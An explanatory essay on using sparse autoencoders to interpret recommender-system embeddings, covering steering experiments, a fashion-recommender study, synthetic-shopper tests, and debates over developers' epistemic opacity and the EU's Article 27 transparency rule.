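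The penalty on activation encourages features to split into narrower ones. Suppose that dog owners and buyers of expensive food have directions in the embeddings that are at right angles to each other. If the autoencoder uses both features to represent a shopper with a strength of 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second, the total activation is 1.5. A single feature for people who buy expensive dog food could point in exactly this shopper's direction, and its activation would be only √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. If there are enough such shoppers and the autoencoder has a spare feature, training will tend to create the narrower feature.

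In tests with artificial shoppers whose behaviour patterns they knew, Kozaczuk and colleagues merged features that pointed in similar directions. For embeddings with 128 numbers, merging raised the typical correlation between a feature and its best-matching pattern from about 0.35 to about 0.70, which means that many of the separate features had each captured only part of a pattern.

With real data, nobody knows the correct number of patterns. Kozaczuk and colleagues point out that anyone can divide a pattern into finer ones or merge two into one. The number of categories an engineer finds therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's width and the strength of the penalty, much as the number of SimClusters communities depends on a setting.

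One remedy is a Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. It has to rebuild each embedding from its first few features alone, then from progressively larger sets that include them. This encourages the early features to be broad and the later ones to capture details. Arviv and colleagues found that it made little difference on MovieLens, but on Last.fm the early features covered large audiences, such as metal listeners, and later ones covered small audiences, such as fans of Nordic melodic death metal.

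### Turning a feature up

A feature could match a genre perfectly without affecting the recommendations. Researchers test for an effect by steering, which means changing the feature's activation, rebuilding the embedding and running the rest of the recommender on the result.

Klenitskiy and colleagues varied the science fiction feature for a viewer whose recommendations were mostly action films and thrillers. Setting it to 2 added several science fiction films to the list. At 5, every film was science fiction, though many were also action films or thrillers. For another viewer, whose whole list was science fiction, setting the feature to −2 removed the genre entirely.

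Across all test viewers, a genre's share of the recommendations rose steadily as its feature's value increased. Settings between −2 and 2 usually reduced accuracy and the variety of films recommended by less than 10 per cent, but settings beyond 5 could reduce both much more. A value of 5 is also higher than almost any in the data, so the all-science-fiction list is better evidence of what the feature can do when forced than of its normal influence.

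Steering also showed that one feature had been mislabeled. In a second transformer, BERT4Rec, the feature that correlated best with westerns had a correlation of only 0.16. Turning it up hardly affected recommendations of westerns but made the model recommend many more war films. Klenitskiy and colleagues concluded that it was really a war feature and that the autoencoder had learned no useful feature for westerns.

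Engineers who already know which genre they want can steer toward it without an autoencoder. Klenitskiy and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on genre labels to find a direction for each genre, then steered the recommender with those directions. This worked about as well as the autoencoder for science fiction, action and fantasy, better for children's films and worse for westerns. The autoencoder's advantage is that it can suggest categories nobody has labeled.

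Spišák and colleagues steered by mixing. They scaled a viewer's activations to add up to 1, giving $\bar z$, and blended them with a profile $\mathbf 1_j$ in which only the chosen feature $j$ is active:

$$\tilde z=(1-\alpha)\,\bar z+\alpha\,\mathbf 1_j$$

For a viewer who liked classic Hollywood films and musicals, blending in 15 per cent of a "love story" feature produced a new list that included *Titanic*, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*, which suited the viewer's existing taste.

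This worked on a recommender called ELSA, which compares embeddings by their angles. On another, MultVAE, choosing the feature that best represented each tag failed completely, because many different tags led to the same feature. Choosing the feature most specific to each tag worked somewhat better, but still not as well as on ELSA. By one measure of how selectively features matched tags, MultVAE had looked more readable than ELSA, so features that are easy to name may still be poor controls.

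Steering can serve sellers as well as viewers. Arviv and colleagues turned up one feature in Bob Dylan's embedding until he appeared in the top 30 recommendations of people who mainly listened to metal, contemporary pop or electronic music and had shown no interest in him. They present this as a way to promote an artist without retraining the recommender, and it would leave no trace in anyone's listening history.

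### Women's clothing in a fashion recommender

Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, looked for categories in a matrix factorization of Amazon fashion ratings. The factorization gave each product 20 numbers, learned only from who had rated what. A Matryoshka autoencoder converted these numbers into 50 features, and Claude Opus 4.5 named each feature from the titles and categories of its top 25 products.

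Six of the 50 features mainly activated on women's products, such as dresses, lingerie and shoes. The researchers describe them as a "gender sensitive axis". But the features group products, and the study had no data on shoppers' gender. Purchases of women's clothing are probably a proxy for gender, as other habits were on Facebook, but the study didn't test whether the features could identify women.

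To test whether the six features affected recommendations, Alfasi and colleagues multiplied the features' activations by 1.5 or 0.5 and produced lists of 50 products for 50 users.

| | Women's products | Men's products | Products shared with the original list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 31% | 100% |
| Six features × 1.5 | 54% | 30% | 97% |
| Six features × 0.5 | 52% | 32% | 97% |

Increasing the features by half raised the share of women's products in the average user's 50-product list by one percentage point, from 26.5 products to about 27. The researchers call this a predictable shift in a controllable axis, and report that the share kept rising gradually when they multiplied the features by up to 16. Half a product is still a very small effect for features that supposedly represent the main division in a clothes shop.

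The opposite movements in the table are weaker evidence than they look. A small change to almost any set of features will push a list slightly one way, and the reverse change will usually push it back. About half of all random sets might raise the share of women's products when turned up. Alfasi and colleagues report no control for this, such as scaling many random sets of six features by the same amounts and counting how often the share moved by a full point. If random sets rarely moved the share that much, the result would be convincing despite its small size.

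The products that changed are better evidence. Turning the six features down made bras, lingerie and flat shoes less common, and jeans and athletic wear more common. A random disturbance would be less likely to affect such closely related products together, although random sets of features would be a useful comparison here too.

Many of the other features had uninformative names. The first 22 mostly received broad labels like "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", which would fit nearly anything in the collection. The next 14 leaned slightly towards men's or women's products, and only the last 14 had clearly specific names. Alfasi and colleagues interpret this as the hierarchy from general to specific that a Matryoshka autoencoder should produce.

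The instructions to Claude may have exaggerated the pattern. The researchers told it to answer "No clear concept" only if it could find no broad theme, and to add a specific subtype whenever a label resembled an earlier one. If Claude named the features in order, the second instruction alone would have made the later names more specific. But the researchers also measured, without a language model, how similar each feature's products were in the original embeddings, and the later features' products were more similar.

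One of the six women's features doesn't fit the hierarchy. It was fourth in the list, among the features that were supposed to be general, but its products were the least alike of all 50 by the similarity score. Claude's label for it may be correct, because women's clothes can have very different buyers, but it shows that a feature with a clear label can still group dissimilar products.

The recommender was also weak. After the autoencoder rebuilt the embeddings, only about 12 in every 10,000 top-ten recommendations matched a product the user had chosen. Alfasi and colleagues attribute this to sparse data, since the average user had rated about eight of nearly 200,000 products. A more accurate recommender might divide shoppers differently.

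### Known patterns and real shoppers

These experiments cannot show how many of a recommender's categories the autoencoder missed, because nobody has a complete list. Kozaczuk and colleagues therefore invented 100,000 shoppers and gave each one two to six of 75 behaviour patterns, such as dog owner, new parent and drone pilot. A language model generated each shopper's purchases, including 5 to 20 per cent unrelated orders as noise.

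They trained a transformer on the purchases, then trained an autoencoder with 300 features on the transformer's embeddings. The autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 patterns (97 per cent). A pattern counted as recovered if at least one feature's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the pattern's direction. Independent component analysis, an older method that looks for statistically independent directions, recovered 59 per cent, and a method based on K-means clusters recovered 52 per cent.

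A cosine of 0.7 is a loose match, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees. But two random directions in 256 dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, so chance can't explain 73 matches. The features were less accurate at measuring how much of a pattern each shopper had. Their typical correlation with the true amounts was 0.28, or 0.54 after merging, compared with 0.62 for independent component analysis.

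The artificial shoppers also suited the method because each was designed as a mixture of a few patterns, which real people might not be. Kozaczuk and colleagues next used the Amazon purchases of 5,027 American volunteers, who had also answered a survey. They counted each person's purchases by category over six months, compressed the counts into embeddings of 128 numbers, and trained an autoencoder with 512 features.

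They then searched for groups of people using plain-language requests such as "new parents". A language model rated how relevant each feature's name and description were to the request, and the program ranked people by their activations on the relevant features. Lift measures how much more often people at the top of the ranking belong to the group than people chosen at random. The baseline compared the text of the request with the names of the categories each person had bought from.

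| Method | Lift, product interests | Lift, life events |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.93 | 5.30 |
| Independent component analysis | 1.86 | 4.75 |
| K-means clusters | 1.85 | 4.29 |
| Text comparison | 1.39 | 2.13 |

The life events were having a baby and moving house, and the figures in the table average the two. Of the people surveyed, 21.5 per cent had moved, so even a perfect search for them would have a lift of only about 4.7. Given the average in the table, the lift for new parents must have been at least 5.9. There were 226 new parents among 4,373 people, so a random selection of 226 would include about 12 of them. The autoencoder's top 226 must have included about 70 or more.

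The two older methods also did much better than the text comparison, so most of the advantage over text came from dividing the embeddings into features, whatever the method. The autoencoder's lead over the older methods was statistically significant but smaller, and it depended partly on the features' names. In a single run where Llama named the features instead of Claude, the lead over independent component analysis on life events fell from 0.32 to about 0.03.

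On MovieLens, the autoencoder's lead over clustering disappeared. For 32 searches such as "Fans of David Lynch films", its lift was 2.53 against 2.16 for clustering on one transformer, and 2.38 against 2.41 on another, but neither difference was statistically significant. However, the autoencoder gave a score to 98 per cent of the people in the groups being searched for, while clustering missed 15 to 19 per cent.

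The autoencoder's features also overlapped less than the clustering method's. The five clustering features that best described the audience of *Jurassic Park* were all kinds of comedy, while the autoencoder's top five were thriller, action, comedy, sequel and science fiction. An engineer who wanted to understand an audience would probably prefer the autoencoder's list, even if both methods found the same people.

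### Searching for private facts

The embeddings didn't include the survey in which the volunteers had reported their new babies, so the search identified these parents from what they bought. The MovieLens embeddings also revealed a little about people's age, gender and occupation, although the recommender had received none of this information. When the search compared someone in one of these demographic groups with someone outside it, it ranked the person in the group higher 58 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This is too weak to identify individuals reliably, but it could still skew the audience of an advert.

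Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that searching embeddings in plain language makes it easier to infer sensitive traits such as recent life events. Anyone with the embeddings and the histories of the few users needed to name the features could do this. A company looking for new parents may now only have to type the request, whereas before it would have needed a list of known parents or a classifier trained for the purpose.

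They add that named features make it possible to find and remove sensitive directions. That could help, but they report no experiments that test it. Feature splitting could leave the same sensitive information in several features, and proxies could preserve it in features with innocent names, so deleting a feature called "new parents" might not stop the recommender from treating new parents as a group.

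### Would random features do as well?

The most serious criticism of sparse autoencoders comes from research on language models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested four designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features packed into 100 numbers. Some features were much rarer than others, as is usual in real data. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, normally a fairly good result, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

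Almost all the recovered features were common. If recommenders behave similarly, an autoencoder would be good at finding comedy and horror but would probably miss a rare grouping like the one with the wrestling video that puzzled Netflix Prize contestants.

Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately limited ones on two real language models. One version kept the features' directions fixed at random values. Another let training move each direction only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third kept the encoder fixed at random values instead, so chance largely determined what activated each feature.

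The limited versions did nearly as well as the ordinary autoencoders. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well a language model could interpret the features, 0.69 against 0.72 on how precisely single features matched known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the models by changing features. A convincing name for a feature, or even a successful edit, is therefore weak evidence that training found a category the model uses.

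The "random" versions were only partly random, because each still had parts that could learn. A cosine of 0.8 also allows a direction to move by about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room in a space with thousands of dimensions. The results show that the usual scores can't distinguish a well-trained autoencoder from a severely restricted one, but not that the features were unrelated to the language models.

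Kozaczuk and colleagues cite this work and a paper by Cui and colleagues (2026), which also found that sparse autoencoders can fail to recover the true features of language models. In response, Kozaczuk's group trained the version with slightly movable directions on their artificial shoppers. It matched the ordinary autoencoder only when the embeddings were very small, with many features for each number in the embedding. With larger embeddings, the ordinary autoencoder recovered the known patterns better. They argue that the criticism applies mainly to autoencoders with a very high ratio of features to numbers, so they left the comparison out of their tests on real data.

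| Study | Numbers per embedding | Features | Features per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, main language model | 2,304 | 73,728 | 32 |
| Klenitskiy and colleagues | 64 | 2,048 | 32 |
| Spišák and colleagues, naming and steering | 1,024 | 8,192 | 8 |
| Kozaczuk and colleagues, purchases | 128 | 512 | 4 |
| Kozaczuk and colleagues, films | 256 | 1,024 | 4 |
| Alfasi and colleagues | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
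| Arviv and colleagues, films | 20 | 22 | 1.1 |
| Arviv and colleagues, music | 100 | 70 | 0.7 |

The reply is persuasive for the artificial shoppers, where the researchers could check the answers. For real shoppers and viewers, it assumes that the ratio is what matters, and running the limited version on MovieLens would have tested that directly. Even if the reply is right, it doesn't apply to the study by Klenitskiy and colleagues, which used the same ratio as the language model experiments. They compared their features for genres, actors and directors with the transformer's original numbers, but not with features with random directions. For anime, *Star Wars* and the 1980s, they report neither comparison.

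## Can developers know what their systems encode?

Researchers disagree about whether the people who build recommenders can know what those systems have learned. Part of the disagreement arises because they use the word "opacity" for several problems with different causes and remedies.

"How the Machine 'Thinks'", a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three reasons a system can be hard to understand. A company may keep its methods secret. Someone who sees the code may lack the training to read it. And a skilled reader with full access may still fail to follow a trained model, because the model combines thousands of numbers at once, while people reason with a few ideas at a time. For developers, the third problem is the one that matters. X reduced the secrecy when it published its ranking weights in August 2026, but secrecy had never been a problem for its own engineers.

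### Algorithm, code and run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguishes between knowing which algorithm a program follows, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened when the program ran on particular hardware and data. Creel argues that a person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the other two. For example, cosmologists knew the mathematics behind two standard software packages but discovered coding errors only when a team compared the packages' results.

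Facebook's hateful advertising categories are an example of developers not knowing what their system produced when it ran. The code worked as intended, but nobody had looked at the categories it generated from real profiles.

Creel also points out that machine learning involves two algorithms, the learning algorithm and the algorithm it produces. Engineers who train a matrix factorization understand the first completely. They can even work through the second by hand, since predicting one rating from 50 factors takes 50 multiplications and some addition. But they can't learn from working through one prediction why the factors have those values, or what the model will predict for other films.

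*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives a stricter definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all of its relevant elements, and essentially opaque if that person never could, given human abilities. Training easily meets the standard for essential opacity. Someone who checked one training step a minute, without stopping, would need 191 years for one pass through the Netflix Prize ratings.

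Creel doesn't think speed is the real obstacle, because people can check a fast calculation afterwards from its records. Following every step wouldn't be enough either, since a reader also has to understand how the steps work together. After 191 years, our checker would know every change to the numbers for *Joan of Arc* and might still not know why they ended up close to those of a wrestling video.

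### What Facebook's engineers told a court

Humphreys mentions a parallel with large scientific projects, in which no one person understands all the work, though he thinks opacity in computing has very different sources. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay on the philosophy blog Digressions & Impressions, connects the two kinds of opacity more closely. A large company can easily have both.

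In March 2022 two Facebook engineering managers testified in a lawsuit over the misuse of user data, and The Intercept (2022) reported on the transcript. Daniel Garrie, a court-appointed expert, asked what personal data about 55 of Facebook's subsystems held. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, replied that he didn't believe any single person could answer, and that even a team would need significant effort. When Garrie asked for a diagram, Zarashaw said that Facebook's engineers rarely made them and that the code was often "its own design document", which he said had terrified him when he joined.

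Garrie also asked how to find out which systems contained data that machines had inferred about users, and Zarashaw answered, "I don't know." Of Garrie's questions, this one is the most closely related to emergent categories.

The testimony may overstate the difficulty, because Facebook was resisting an order to hand over more data. Zarashaw also said that teams could trace some of the data with enough work. This ignorance is therefore very different from the kind Humphreys describes, since Facebook could have reduced it by paying people to keep records. Meta replied that it was no surprise that one engineer didn't know where all user data was, and pointed to its investments in data controls.

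An internal Facebook document from 2021, also quoted by The Intercept, is harder to dismiss as a legal tactic. The document said the company lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data, so it couldn't confidently promise not to use particular data for a particular purpose.

### Engineers who listen to the music

Nick Seaver, an anthropologist at Tufts University, studied the people who build music recommenders for his book *Computing Taste* (2022). He began his fieldwork at conferences because companies rarely let researchers in (interview in Musicology Now, 2023).

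The developers in Seaver's account are often music enthusiasts, and they constantly interpret what their programs produce. They look at a cluster of songs, decide whether it makes sense, and change a setting if it doesn't. Many consider their feeling for music essential to the job. Glenn McDonald worked this way at Spotify on genres such as piano rock.

This makes it harder to say whether developers can know what their systems encode. If they keep adjusting a system until its categories sound right to them, they will know a good deal about those categories, partly because they helped to make them. But much of that knowledge is in their memory and listening skill, and the company may lose it when they leave. Seaver's fieldwork can show how developers think, but not what share of a system's categories they understand. The large transformers of 2026 also give developers fewer settings to adjust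 by ear.

### Categories without concepts

Some writers think developers cannot know what these systems encode, because the categories correspond to no human concept. Fazi (2021), in *Beyond Human*, describes deep learning as computation "no longer constrained by human modes of representation".

The best argument for this view begins with the fact that training keeps whatever numbers reduce a recommender's error, whether or not they match our words. Burrell's example was a small neural network that recognized handwritten digits. Its internal units didn't divide the task into features a person might expect, such as bars and loops. A category in a recommender could similarly be a mixture of sixty weak regularities, such as who shares an account and which films a shop once displayed together. Any accurate description of that category may be nearly as long as the list of numbers itself.

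Even a clear cluster can be hard to name. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity*, a 2022 conference abstract, describes cases where scientists need theoretical assumptions about a subject to interpret the model they are using to learn about it. Films are an easy case because we already know characters such as Hannibal Lecter. If a recommender found a previously unknown kind of shopper, its engineers would need some theory of shoppers to recognize it.

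But this argument shows only that learned categories aren't guaranteed to match human concepts. They often do match, though it takes an experiment to find out whether they do in a given system. Two different algorithms, years apart, found nearly the same two main divisions in the Netflix ratings, and people could name both.

People can also make new concepts. McDonald found a cluster of bands and then named it "stomp and holler". Even when a category has no name, an engineer can still find out who is in it, which data produced it and what the system does with it. The claim that developers *cannot* know what their systems encode is therefore too strong, though some categories will probably never have a short and accurate name.

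### Better tools

Alfasi and colleagues, by contrast, found readable features in their fashion recommender and concluded that the opacity of such embeddings "is not fundamental" and that researchers can recover their meaning after training.

The strongest support for this comes from Kozaczuk and colleagues' experiment with artificial shoppers, in which an autoencoder found nearly all the known patterns of behaviour. They varied the number of patterns from 15 to 75, and each time the autoencoder's estimates of shoppers' patterns reached about three-quarters of the accuracy of the best possible linear method, so the result didn't depend on choosing 75. On real film data, the features retained 96 to 97 per cent of the variation in the embeddings, which left little information that could represent a hidden category.

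Even if 1,024 features together retain nearly all the information, an engineer still has to guess what each one means. Autoencoders with partly random features also score almost as well as ordinary ones on the usual tests, at least in language models.

The fashion study is a narrow basis for a claim about collaborative filtering in general. It covers one kind of shop, where the catalogue already separates women's products from men's. It used an arbitrarily chosen number of factors and trained on 40 per cent of the users. The study shows that the opacity isn't total, but before calling it "not fundamental", one would also want an explanation of the many features with uninformative labels.

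### Arbitrary coordinates

There may often be no fact for developers to know about what a system encodes. An engineer can rotate the axes of a matrix factorization and get different factors with exactly the same predictions, so it makes little sense to ask what factor 12 "really" means. The number of categories is just as arbitrary, since it depends partly on the researchers' settings.

On this view, engineers should judge a recommender by its predictions and not worry about its internal workings. Humphreys made a similar argument about scientific computing in 2004, writing that scientists who can't remove the opacity of a process should treat it as a black box and improve it by trial and error. Companies already do this when they try a new ranking on some of their users and keep it if those users watch more.

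Single coordinates are arbitrary, but properties that stay the same under every rotation are not. Rotating the axes doesn't change who sees each advert. If a model shows a sawmill job to nine men for every woman, it will do so in any coordinates, and somebody might have good reason to know that. Similarly, if a model predicts that the same people will like two films, rotation won't change that prediction.

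Good predictions can also hide a mistake. Creel values transparency partly because it helps people find artifacts, by which she means results that a system's designers neither expected nor wanted. An engineer who looks only at the total error could easily miss an artifact that affects a few obscure films.

### Evidence about the audience

Emily Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that what she calls link uncertainty limits our ability to understand the world with a model more than the model's complexity does. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about.

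Her simplest example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are the same kind. After enough moves, the board becomes segregated. Anyone can understand this model completely, but it doesn't explain why a real city is segregated until somebody shows that residents choose their homes this way. Researchers later found limited evidence that they do.

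Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One predicts diseases from medical records, another identifies skin cancer from photographs, and a third predicts sexual orientation from faces. We understand the most from the skin cancer network, because doctors already know a lot about how the look of a mole relates to cancer. We understand the least from the sexual orientation network. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell a gay person from a straight one 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network had also picked up grooming and the conventions of dating-site photographs, which are not evidence about hormones.

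The label "not a young male" for an attribute in a Netflix recommender is a claim about viewers. Developers could confirm it by surveying a few hundred viewers, but not by inspecting the weights.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, replies that Sullivan has misdescribed the gap. She argues that a machine learning model starts out with a link to the world because it learned from real data, but that we don't know the causes behind the patterns it found. She calls this mechanism uncertainty. Her account seems to fit recommenders better than Sullivan's. Spotify's records leave little doubt that the artists in "escape room" shared listeners, but why they did is an open question.

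Both philosophers are mainly concerned with using a model to understand something else. Sullivan accepts that a black box makes it harder to understand the model itself, which is sometimes what people need to understand. Ali and colleagues discovered that Facebook's software steered adverts according to pictures that no human could see, which no amount of evidence about jobs, or about the men and women who want them, would have revealed.

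### Four tests

Arguments about "the categories" in general can go on indefinitely. For a particular category, an engineer can run four tests.

One way to test whether the data support a category is to train the system again from a different random start and look for the same category. Suppose an engineer working with Netflix's 17,770 films lists the 50 that belong to the category most strongly in each run. Two unrelated lists would share 0.14 films on average, so even ten shared films would be strong evidence that the data support the grouping. The engineer has to search the whole second model for the best match, since one factor in the first run may be spread over several in the second. Comparing the models' recommendations is not enough. Alfasi and colleagues found that two kinds of autoencoder produced top-ten lists with 87.5 per cent of their products in common, but two models can agree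 about products and still divide them into different features.

In another test, people try to spot the word that doesn't belong in a group. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues introduced it in "Reading Tea Leaves" (2009) for topic models, which group words by the documents they appear in. They showed people five leading words from a topic and one word from elsewhere. Most people can pick "apple" out of a list with dog, cat, horse, pig and cow, but if the topic makes no sense, they can only guess. Models with better predictions sometimes had topics that made less sense to people, so developers can't assume that a more accurate model will be easier to understand.

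If five films come from a category and one is an intruder, a guess finds the intruder one time in six, so about five of 30 people should succeed by luck. Nine or more will succeed by luck about one time in twenty, so an engineer who uses nine as the threshold and tests 1,000 meaningless categories will see about 50 of them pass. Fourteen or more correct answers would occur by luck only about once in 8,000 tests. A category that fails may still be real, because films that share an audience can look unrelated to everyone else.

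The engineer can also remove the category and check whether the recommendations change more than they do after removing random features of the same size. If they change more, the system was using the category. If predictions of withheld choices also get worse, the category had captured something true about people. This test can fail when the system has the same information from several sources. Many habits correlate with gender, for example, so an engineer who removed only one of them might wrongly conclude that gender plays no part.

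The remaining test is whether the category's label predicts new members. For example, a factor might separate some old black-and-white films from recent ones in colour. To choose between the labels "old films" and "black-and-white films", the engineer picks 100 films that weren't used to name the factor, 50 with high scores on it and 50 with low ones.

| Label | High-scoring films it fits | Low-scoring films it fits | Films it sorts correctly |
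|---|---|---|---|
| Old films | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70 of 100 |
| Black-and-white films | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 80 of 100 |

Guessing would sort about 50 correctly. "Black-and-white films" is the better label because, although it misses more of the high-scoring films, it includes far fewer of the others.

The label "black-and-white films" may still describe the category poorly. Suppose that the catalogue has 10,000 films and only 100 of them score high. At the same rates, the label fits 70 of those 100, but it also fits 990 of the other 9,900. Someone who searched for black-and-white films would get 1,060 results, and only 6.6 per cent of them would belong to the category. The label is still informative, because that is 6.6 times the rate in the whole catalogue. The label "old films" would do worse, at 2 per cent. The same caution applies to the labels that Kozaczuk and colleagues used to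 search for people with recent life events.

These tests can separate the three views of opacity. If a category disappears when the engineer retrains the system, there was probably nothing to know. If its label reliably picks out new members, the tools have worked. To support the view that some categories are unknowable, researchers would have to find a category that reappears in every run and clearly affects the recommendations, even though nobody can tell which item doesn't belong in it and no label predicts its members. The wrestling video and the Dickens serial might have been in such a category, but nobody has published the tests.

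### Article 27

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to set out the "main parameters" of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions. Platforms must give the criteria that matter most in deciding what a user sees, and the reasons for their relative importance. They must also describe any options users have for changing the parameters.

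A "parameter" here is a criterion such as a user's location or past purchases, not one of the billion parameters in a Netflix model, and a company can comply without interpreting any latent factors. But Article 27 is based on the assumption that developers know which criteria matter most and why. That assumption was fair for a formula with written weights. For a transformer that works from a user's history, "posts you have interacted with" is a true but almost useless answer, because it would be equally true of a system that had learned to favour angry posts.

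To rank the criteria properly, engineers would have to apply the removal test to the system's inputs. If hiding a user's viewing history changes 40 of the top 50 recommendations and hiding the location changes three, viewing history ranks higher. Redundancy is a problem here too, because hiding a user's age might change nothing if the system can infer it from the viewing history. A platform could then honestly call age unimportant and still treat old and young users very differently.

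Article 27 also assumes that somebody in the company can find out what goes into the system. Facebook's 2021 internal document suggests this assumption was unsafe there, at least before the act applied.

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford warned against equating seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is more hopeful that readers who understand the basics of recommenders can tell which details are worth disclosing. For disclosures under Article 27, the results of removal tests would probably be more useful than a longer list of inputs.

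Enforcement has so far dealt with whether companies tell users enough about their recommenders, and not with the harder question of whether their engineers know enough. In June 2025 the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, accepted binding commitments from the marketplace AliExpress that covered, among other things, the transparency of its recommenders. In February 2026 it opened an investigation of the fashion retailer Shein, partly over the same transparency duty.

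In October 2025, in a case brought by the campaign group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands an easy way to choose a feed without profiling, and to stop the apps from undoing that choice. Meta's engineers can comply without knowing what a user's profile contains, as long as they know how to switch it off.

The Commission has gone further with X, under separate rules on the risks that large platforms create. In January 2025 it asked X for internal documents about its recommender and recent changes to it, and a year later it extended its investigation to X's move to a recommender based on Grok. Engineers can only hand over what they have written down, which at Facebook, according to Zarashaw, was often just the code.
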